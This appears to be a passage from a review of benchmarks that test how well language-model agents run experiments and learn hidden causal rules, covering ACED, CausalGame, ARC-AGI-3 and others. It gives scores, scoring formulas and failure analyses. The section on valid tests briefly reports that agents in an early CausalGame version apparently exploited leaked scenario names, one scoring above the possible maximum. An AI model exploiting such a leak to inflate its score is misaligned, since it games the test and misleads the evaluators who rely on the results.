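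Lange and Kording point out that many organisms thrive with little ability to form or reason with an internal model, and that people's models are approximate and only need to be good enough for the task. These observations are mostly compatible with the DeepMind theorems. An animal with a few goals in a stable habitat is outside the theorems' assumptions, and the theorems' definition of a model includes any information contained in an agent's choices, even if the agent never reasons with it.

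The remaining disagreement is about how general the ability is. If human skill at causal learning depends on sparse causes, familiar kinds of objects and helpful explanations, an AI agent's skill may depend on similar conditions. An agent that experiments well on ordinary software, which people designed for other people to understand, might do much worse on a biological system with many weak causes. Lange and Kording make a theoretical argument and do not compare agents across such settings experimentally, so their argument is more a reason for caution about general claims than evidence that the skill fails to transfer.

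Theory therefore allows an agent to learn how to experiment without having experimented. A language model could learn from textbooks why doctors assign treatments at random, and then propose a trial for the patients in systems A and B. But someone would still have to run the trial, unless the model's data or prior knowledge already settled which system it was facing.

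## Testing language-model agents on hidden causal systems

Researchers test whether a language model can investigate a system that nobody has described. They invent one, hide how it works and let the model experiment on it.

Researchers first write a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. The agent sees the variables' names and perhaps a short story about them. When it asks for an experiment, software uses the equations to generate data. After a limited number of experiments, the agent submits an answer, which might be a causal graph, a formula or a recommended action. Because the software has the equations, it can score any answer, including one the researchers never thought of. The blicket detector works similarly, but these systems also have noise, hidden common causes and sometimes dozens of variables.

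### Fifteen experiments on a failing system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models a series of production systems, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, whose output had fallen. Each system, or "world", has about 25 settings the agent can change and 26 signals it can measure.

In one greenhouse, the plants get about 12 pulses of irrigation a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture rise and fall with the yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned each setting's causal role at random, so an agent that knows a lot about greenhouses still has to experiment.

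The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, change any combination of settings on a fresh batch of 400, or run Python code on its data. It then recommends a fix. If U(a) is the average true output after action a, and a* is the best action that a computer search of the hidden model can find, the benefit of the recommendation is

B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(nothing)] / [U(a*) − U(nothing)])

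A fix that changes nothing or makes things worse scores 0. To pass, a fix must score at least 0.9, which requires changing the right settings to roughly the right values. In the greenhouse, the best irrigation rate raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If no other fix could do better, a recommendation would have to raise the yield to at least 1,005 grams to pass.

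The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each useful setting works. The researchers accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

In the results published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had its answers accepted in 43% of worlds and GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had its answers accepted in 17%. These are averages of three runs on the same 54 worlds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4%.

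Each world has one of nine causal structures, chosen to mislead anyone who picks a fix from correlations without testing it. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each model's fix worked, whether or not the model's explanation was right.

| Structure | What the agent has to do | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Act on the original cause, not on something that merely correlates with output | 53 | 61 | 61 |
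| Selection | Compare interventions, because the existing records leave out some cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | Move a setting the opposite way from what the correlation suggests | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Find the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | Ignore a setting that changes the reported output but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
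| Dose window | Find the best value between too little and too much | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Fix two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Combine two settings that work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | Treat only the subgroup that benefits, and fix a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Opus come from one run on a larger set of 540 worlds. Those for Astra and Sol come from 18 attempts at each structure, so 6% means one success. Synergy pairs resemble the conjunctive rule in blicket experiments because changing either setting alone does little. Opus almost never solved them, while the two OpenAI models solved at least half.

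### When the question is already posed

In a second part of ACED, the agent is told what to find out. In some tasks, it must identify all the causes or effects of a variable. In others, it must make a decision, such as choosing a treatment that improves one outcome without harming another. The agent has only four turns, so it can't explore for long.

The ranking changes a great deal when the models use a harness that separates planning, coding and interpretation. With it, Opus 5.5 was right on 94% of the main tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90% and GPT-6 Astra on only 41%. Astra scored 45% on a larger set of similar tasks without any data, by guessing.

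Much of this reversal seems to come from the harness. With a simpler harness that also allowed code, Astra scored 77% and Gemini 79%. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues note that some agents lost accuracy when they used up their few turns writing code.

Gemini scored at least 79% with every harness that let it collect data, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. Answering a causal question may therefore take different skills from working out which question to ask. But the repair tasks are also longer, require more record-keeping and involve finding the right dose, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused Gemini's difficulty.

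### Where investigations stop

The software can score every intervention an agent tries as if it were the final answer, so the researchers can see how far each repair got. In the table below, a "true lever" is a setting that acts on the cause of the problem. It counts as tested only if the agent changed it on its own. The figures are percentages of worlds in each model's first run.

| Stage reached | Astra | Sol | Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
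|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever | 94 | 91 | 59 | 67 | 67 | 57 | 15 |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 63 | 59 | 54 | 13 |
| Ran a working fix | 50 | 44 | 39 | 33 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 50 | 39 | 33 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Also explained the problem | 41 | 43 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Two agents can fail equally often for quite different reasons. The OpenAI models nearly always found a lever, but about half the time they missed the right dose or a second setting. Opus tested levers less often, but it ran a working fix almost as often as it tested a lever in the helpful direction. Gemini tested levers in the helpful direction more often than Opus but rarely turned them into a fix.

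Across all 12 models, agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation.

Agents were more likely to fail to use good evidence when answering posed questions. In 35% of failed runs without a turn limit, the agent had already produced strong evidence for the right answer. A language model judged the evidence for this figure, and its judgements matched a human's on 85% of sampled turns.

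Memory also limited some agents. In the standard repair test, an agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, though it can run code on all the data it has collected. When the researchers supplied the full conversation history, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the rate for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 4% to 19%. Opus found more working fixes but hardly improved its explanations, and Sol's results did not change. Keeping track of hypotheses over many steps was also an important bottleneck in *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (2025), which gives agents noise-free answers about hidden graphs and equations.

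Results of this size should be treated with caution, because Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds under identical conditions. By the usual statistical test, a gap as large as the one between the first two runs would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. Either the gap was a rare chance result or something varies between whole runs that the test doesn't capture. The evidence for Astra is somewhat better, since its 56% acceptance rate with full history was higher than in any of its three ordinary runs (41%, 48% and 39%), but there was only one run with full history.

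The number of experiments allowed also affected the results, at least for Opus. Doubling the budget to 30 experiments raised its acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. Cutting the budget to eight lowered its share of working fixes from 39% to 26%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### A simple script does about as well

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also wrote a script that takes one batch of measurements and ranks every setting by how strongly it correlates with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of one or two of them. With the same limit of 15 experiments, the script found a working fix in 51% of worlds, and Astra, the best agent, found one in 53%. On the larger set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus fixed 36.5%.

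An agent can therefore fix half of these worlds without understanding confounding or selection. The correlations are often misleading, but they narrow 25 settings to three, and the experiments show which of the three work. A script that changed settings at random fixed only 13% of the worlds, so the shortlist and the systematic testing matter.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The script keeps all its data in memory, and its designers knew what kinds of worlds it would face, while an agent had to devise a method from a description of the problem. But the agents could run Python and had enough turns for a similar procedure. They may have struggled partly with choosing a systematic plan and sticking to it, a more ordinary weakness than being unable to reason about causes.

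The script explains the problem poorly, and it never fixed a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype. It fixed about 68% of worlds in the other seven structures. An agent that regularly repaired two independent causes would do something the script can't, but so far the agents have almost never done this.

A specialised algorithm also matched the best agent on posed questions, scoring 96% against 94% for Opus.

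### Learning only from survivors

The main difficulty in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is misleading data. An agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and inspects the ones that return. It then submits a final design, which the software tests on 1,000 drones.

In some scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so many of the surviving drones have damaged antennas. This makes it look as though antennas need more protection when they need less.

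None of the 30 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came close to the best possible survival rates of 78–85%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 68%. Drones with random designs survived 52% of the time. When a script sent out ten random designs and a language model only analysed the results, average survival was 57.5%, in the lower part of the range for full agents.

Some agents also abandoned good designs. In nearly 10% of 504 antenna games, an agent tried a suitably low level of antenna protection but submitted a much higher one. Even when a design succeeded, the agent's explanation rarely identified the hidden mechanism, as judged by language models.

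Surprisingly, in scenarios with biased records, agents that ran their own experiments did no better than models that received all the available data at once and had a single turn to answer. The agents averaged 63.8% survival, compared with 65.4% for the single-turn models. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so experimenting may have helped while another difference lowered survival.

The models' rankings in this game were also only weakly related to their rankings on most other benchmarks, which tended to agree with one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests largely miss causal thinking. The weak relationship is some evidence that the game measures a distinct ability, but probably not one specific to experimenting, because the rankings with and without experiments were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.65). The game also separates models poorly, because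 only 16 points separated the best model from a random design, while a single model's scores typically had a standard deviation of 4 to 10 points.

### Recovering the whole graph

An agent can repair a greenhouse or protect a drone without knowing most of the causal graph, but *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) asks agents to identify the whole graph. The agents see 15 to 50 observations of four to seven variables, can set one variable at a time until a small budget runs out, and then submit a graph.

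The main score, F1, combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent found. The comparison algorithm uses statistical independence to find connections, then intervenes on the variable with the most arrows of unknown direction.

| Method | F1 without interventions | F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
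| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Interventions tripled the algorithm's score but did not improve the language models' scores. Part of the algorithm's gain comes from the scoring method. When the data don't settle an arrow's direction, the algorithm leaves the arrow undirected, and this counts as a miss. The language models guessed more freely and so had less room to improve. That doesn't explain why Sonnet's score fell. Deb and colleagues suggest that the model may have changed correct guesses after seeing the new data, but with only eight systems at each difficulty level, the fall could be due to chance.

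A program that drew random graphs without using any data scored 23.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4. The true graphs were so dense that random arrows were often right. At the easiest level, five of the six pairs of variables were connected. With sparser graphs, the program's score fell to 16.9%.

The conditions also suited the algorithm, because every effect was linear and there were no hidden common causes. Sonnet did better than the algorithm where data were scarcest. Neither language model is among the leading systems of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence about what current agents can do.

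### Do agents use their results?

An agent can appear to experiment well while ignoring the results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested for this by giving agents false results. The agents had five rounds to find genes that affect a property of human cells, such as the production of an immune signal. In each round they chose 128 of more than 18,000 genes, and software looked up the measurements from published experiments.

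In the scrambled condition, the software attached each measurement to the wrong gene. The list contained the same numbers as before, but they no longer indicated which genes mattered. The table gives the number of successful choices, or "hits", averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
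| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three did slightly better with false results. Choosing genes at random gave 30.3 hits, so Claude's lead came from what it already knew about genes.

Another possibility is that the results contained nothing worth learning, in which case the scrambling would not have hurt even a perfect experimenter. But at least one dataset did contain something to learn, because a Gaussian process, a classical method that uses the results for tested genes to predict those for similar ones, found 148 hits there, while the Llama agent found 39. In the other datasets, the Gaussian process did no better than random choice. Gupta and colleagues report that classical methods consistently beat the agents, but this claim depends on picking the better of two classical methods for each dataset, and even then Llama narrowly won on one.

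These were also old or small models. GPT-6 Astra repaired half of ACED's worlds, and it must have used its experimental results to do so, because the settings' names gave no clue to what they did. But ACED did not include a scrambled version, which would have shown how much of each agent's success depended on its own experiments.

Newer agents can still misuse their results. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on two benchmarks. In NewtonBench, agents work out altered laws of physics. For example, an agent might choose two masses and the distance between them, measure the force, and look for the altered law of gravity. The other benchmark, ActiveSciBench, introduced in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), includes a similar task about the speed of enzyme reactions.

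On NewtonBench, agents most often failed by making claims that their own data did not support. On the enzyme task, they more often considered too few explanations. In about a quarter of failures on both, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept believing the hypothesis.

Yu and colleagues then built a harness that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and makes the agent review this record before giving its final answer. With the same limits on experiments, accuracy rose by up to a fifth on each benchmark relative to the best alternative. As in ACED, better record-keeping made some agents better experimenters without changing the underlying model.

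### Experiments from real laboratories

Agents do better on some tasks that use real measurements. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six tasks built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In one, an agent tests enzyme variants from a pool of 20,000, choosing 96 in each of four rounds. To succeed, it must find enough good variants and produce a model that ranks variants it has not tested.

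GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its 18 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 67%. Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that strategies that ignored experimental results almost always failed. The agents had up to eight hours, their makers' coding software and access to web search, with known sources of the answers blocked. They could also draw on general scientific knowledge, which ACED was designed to make useless. Any of these differences from ACED might explain why Opus came so close to Astra here.

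Agents that did well at modelling the system did not always do well at finding good designs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 delivered a good enough model in 11 of 18 attempts but found enough good designs in only five. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, succeeded at modelling in six attempts and at finding designs in 11. This resembles the differences between ACED's stages, except that finding good designs is not the same as choosing informative tests. An agent can find many good enzymes by testing close relatives of one that already works, and learn little from those tests.

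### What a valid test needs

The problems in these studies suggest several controls:

- Prior knowledge should not give away the answer. ACED's authors had Opus answer 360 questions about cause and effect without data, once with realistic names and once with anonymous ones. It scored 45% and 44%, so the names seem to reveal little. In an early version of CausalGame, the software leaked the names of the scenarios. Agents that repeated a leaked name in their reports survived 18.5 points more often than agents did after the researchers fixed the problem. One model reached 94%, above the best rate that should have been possible, so it may have exploited something more than the name.
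- Some runs should use scrambled results. If the score does not fall, the agent was not using its experiments. A classical method should also run on the true results, to check that they contain something to learn.
- Scripts should set the scale. A random answer shows what guessing can achieve, a fixed list of tests shows whether adapting to results matters, and a simple search like ACED's shows how much a system demands beyond persistence.
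- Budgets should be equal in memory and computation as well as in experiments. In ACED, the leading models could write up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) per reply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could write only 32,768. This probably does not explain Gemini's poor repairs, since Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same limit and found far more working fixes.
- Researchers should repeat whole runs and use many systems. A single run could have put Sol's acceptance rate in ACED at either 22% or 43%.
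- Agents should sometimes work with experiments that another learner chose. In Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model predicts new results either from experiments it chose itself or from ones that an algorithm chose for their expected information gain. The second condition works like a yoked control, which most of the benchmarks described here lack.

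## Testing agents in unfamiliar interactive worlds

An agent repairing one of ACED's greenhouses knows that its goal is to raise the yield, and it knows which settings it can change. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to find out what the buttons do, and perhaps also what counts as winning.

### Exploring before the question arrives

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a protocol that separates exploration from scoring. An agent first explores an environment with no goal or rewards. It can act for as long as it likes and reset the environment at any time. When it decides it has learned enough, it moves on to a scored task based on the same environment. It knows from the start what type of task to expect, but not the details.

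AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells move, grow or react to clicks. Some worlds resemble arcade games, while others imitate things like plant growth, and 17 of them involve chance. Each world comes with three tasks, making 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence of moves with part of the grid hidden, then picks which of six pictures shows the hidden part at the end.
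- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent has to say when.
- In planning, the agent has to turn part of the grid into a given pattern, without being able to reset.

A correct prediction or plan scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. In change detection, an answer more than one step too early scores 0, but a late answer earns partial credit. If the rule changes at step t* and the agent gives a later step t, then

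score = 1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

For example, if the rule changes at step 10, an agent that answers "step 20" scores 0.71.

The researchers recruited 517 people online, and about 20 of them attempted each problem. They also tested five models of the time: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The best model, o3, scored 27.5%, while people scored 90.2%. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, which scored 39.9%. Opus 4.6 did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at change detection (19.8%). The paper has no results for newer models, so the gap may have narrowed.

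The human figure is also higher than a typical person's score, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of human scores on each problem to allow for participants who made little effort. If a quarter of the participants solved a problem and everyone else failed, the human score for that problem was 1. Each model had only one attempt.

Two computer baselines make the scores easier to interpret. A program that acted at random reached the planning goal 40% of the time when it had up to 1,000 steps, so some of the goals don't require much understanding. Another program had a perfect copy of every world's rules but still did worse than people on all three types of task, partly because it could search only ten steps ahead when planning. An agent with a good world model may therefore still score low because it fails to use the rules it knows.

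How agents explored is more direct evidence. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of their earlier sequence of actions. On a scale where 1 means an identical order of actions, the sequences before and after a reset scored 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were running controlled experiments by repeating a sequence with one change. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether resets caused the better scores.

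People also did nothing more often than models, which can reveal how a world behaves by itself. This comparison is less fair, because the human version ran in real time and recorded a "do nothing" action whenever someone paused, while a model had to choose that action.

Each world's program contains rules that take effect only under certain conditions. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of these rules, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5% and o3 78.4%. Most models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. But o3 scored higher overall than Claude despite triggering fewer rules, and both scored far below people despite triggering most of them. Failing to gather evidence therefore seems to explain only part of the gap with people. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. They sometimes identified that a test contradicted the rules they had inferred but still answered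 according to those rules.

### Games without instructions

AutumnBench doesn't penalize exploration, so an agent that understands a world after ten actions can score the same as one that needs a thousand. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, introduced the first ARC test in 2019 as a set of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 is the first interactive version.

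The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions tell the agent that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win or what the keys do.

The foundation set up a small game studio to build the games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents with goals. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Automated players then pressed buttons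 at random for up to a million steps to check that they would not beat any level after the first by luck.

The test has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games show people what the test is like. Another 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, whose developers could in principle see the games as they pass through their servers. The last 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

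Scores on the public set are weak evidence of how an agent handles something new, because developers can study the games. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the set by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a system called Tycho, which scored 100% on the public set in July 2026. However, Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set, so outsiders can study how agents succeed or fail only on those games, which are easier.

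Liew (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple strategies such as repeating one action can beat all 25 public games, ten of them in a single step. Nobody could legitimately complete six levels in one step, so this result probably reflects faults in the software, or what Liew counted as a win, more than the games themselves.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

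The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants had no special training and could attempt each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

No individual came close to solving all the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

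The forum user momom2 argues that the selection of games and the scoring rules guaranteed high human scores. The criticism is fair about the "100%", since an agent that scored 100% would be doing much better than a typical person. But people who failed to finish a game had usually completed some of its levels, so the criticism doesn't explain why the leading models scored 0.5% or less at launch.

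### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 uses a measure called relative human action efficiency. The baseline for each level, h, is the number of actions taken by the median person among those who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%. By the same formula, an agent that takes 100 actions would score 1%. However, the launch report says that official testers stop an agent at five times the human baseline to save money, so they would stop this agent at 50 actions and it would score 0.

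The cap of 1.15 dates from 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Before then, the baseline was the second-best person's action count, and the highest possible score for a level was 1. The equation in the launch report applies the new cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.15², or 1.32. But the report's text and the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum. An agent reaches this maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

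Later levels count for more. The score for a game with n levels is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number:

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Suppose an agent playing a six-level game matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or 33%.

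A second cap limits E to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes only the first four of six levels can't score more than 10/21, or about 48%, however fast it is. An agent that completes all six can't score more than 100%, so a level score above 1 can only offset a weaker score on another level in the game. The final result is the average over all the games.

### What an action count leaves out

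Counting actions penalises blind trial and error and measures people and programs by how much experience of a game they needed. But the count combines the actions an agent uses to learn the rules with those it uses to win.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions, and a player who already knew the rules could finish it in 10. One agent uses 10 actions on well-chosen experiments and then wins in 10 more. Another guesses the goal from how the board looks, does no experiments and wins by a clumsy 20-action route. Both score 100%. The foundation also estimates the shortest route through each game, so it could report how many extra actions an agent used, but that count would still not separate experiments from mistakes.

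The weighting also means that extra actions spent exploring early lower the score only slightly. In a six-level game, an agent that took three times as many actions as people on the first level and matched them on the rest would score 96%. This seems reasonable, since the first level is where a newcomer should explore, but it means an agent can experiment inefficiently at the start and still score highly.

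Reasoning steps and code don't count as actions, so an agent can work through thousands of plans before it presses a key. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model wrote route-finding software for a maze game, which the human players had no means of doing. Scores rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the standard conditions, and to 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt.

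ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A model's score therefore depends mostly on how many levels it can work out. The designers had instead predicted that AI systems would complete games but need many more actions than people.

Finally, the games are deterministic, so unlike in ACED or a laboratory, an agent never has to repeat an experiment to tell a real effect from chance.

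### How models failed in spring 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded runs from when leading models still scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare each strategy with the models' stated reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common types of failure.

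The most common failure was to learn what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to copy the target pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. It scored 0%, while eight of the 11 people who tried the game completed it.

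Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. It wasted its actions testing ideas from the wrong game and again scored 0%.

The third failure was winning a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions under the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and the model never got past it. This example is limited evidence, because five of the ten people who tried ka59 didn't get past the second level either.

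The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it without enough testing, even when the theory was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble choosing one, and it didn't act on a good explanation once it had one. In the game ar25, for example, it correctly described a mirror effect, then went on to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

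This is useful but not very precise evidence about where the loop failed. ARC Prize does not say how many runs showed each type of failure. GPT-5.5's reasoning is normally hidden, so the staff ran it in a special mode that prompted it for more explanation, which may have changed how it played. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its moves.

### People and current agents on the same games

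*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) is a more recent comparison that uses 20 text games. Players know the goal and the available actions but not the rules, many of which defy common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. Each agent played the five hardest games ten times in a row and the others five times, and could use what it had learned in earlier attempts. The researchers ran each series of attempts three times per game with each of 11 models. Between 21 and 30 students also played each game.

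The table shows some of the results, with scores adjusted to a common scale. All the models used the same general-purpose harness.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
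| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peaks than any agent, but this compares the best of more than 20 students in each game with a model's average over three runs. Opus 5.5 beat the average of the top five students on both measures, so it must have done better than most of the students.

The top three students varied their approach more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. This fits the scores in the table, since an agent that keeps repeating a fairly good strategy will have a high average but may never find a better one.

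The difference in recovery is probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked these students for their high peak scores, which favours anyone who happened to set a record after a bad attempt. The comparison shows only how successful students play, and others may have recovered no more often than the agents.

The logs give some idea of how agents get stuck. In Gemforge, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems. In one run, after several failures, Claude Opus 5 concluded that better gems were impossible and went back to the recipes it knew. In Poisoner, players work out a king's tastes from which dishes he accepts. Kimi K3 used each response to decide which property of the food to test next, whereas GPT-5 Mini, in one run, kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

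Agents had the advantage over students in games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation. Opus 5.5 beat the best student in Redeye, where the player must piece together clues and then carry out every step of a rescue. It also won in Model Auditor, where successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions. Some students did less testing in the later rounds of that game, perhaps because it was tedious. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore be that they keep testing when an experiment has many steps.

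An agent could know the rules and still fail. In Haunted Inn, the player has to give each guest a room that is safe for them. One run of Opus 5 stated the relevant rules correctly but assigned rooms without planning ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. On the next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed but only 2.2 when the details did, while Opus 5's gain fell from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Some agents had learned which actions worked but not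 why, and kept choosing the same position on a menu after the items had moved.

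## How the ability grows with scale, reasoning and memory

Three years before ARC-AGI-3, DeepMind researchers trained an agent to explore unfamiliar worlds and studied what made it better at this. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the agent, AdA, a neural network that moved around simulated three-dimensional rooms. Hidden rules determined what happened when objects met. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA knew its goal but often had to find out which objects to combine, and some combinations made the goal impossible to reach.

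AdA attempted each task several times and kept its memory from one attempt to the next. Its network's weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement between attempts had to come from its memory. AdA adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people who had trained in the same kind of world.

Networks adapted better when they were larger, had longer memories, or trained on a larger and more varied set of tasks. Longer memory may help because AdA received 7.5 images a second, so six 40-second attempts produced 1,800 images. An agent that could look back over only the last few hundred might have forgotten its first experiments by the final attempt. Networks that could look back at stored records of earlier moments adapted in these worlds, but an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into a fixed amount of memory, could not adapt at all.

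Size and variety alone were not enough. Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so software kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability. Early in training, the larger networks also partly imitated a smaller one that had already learned. AdA had no abilities outside these worlds, so the study can't show whether skill at exploring grows with general ability. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence on this question because the models that play it also take many other tests.

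### ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

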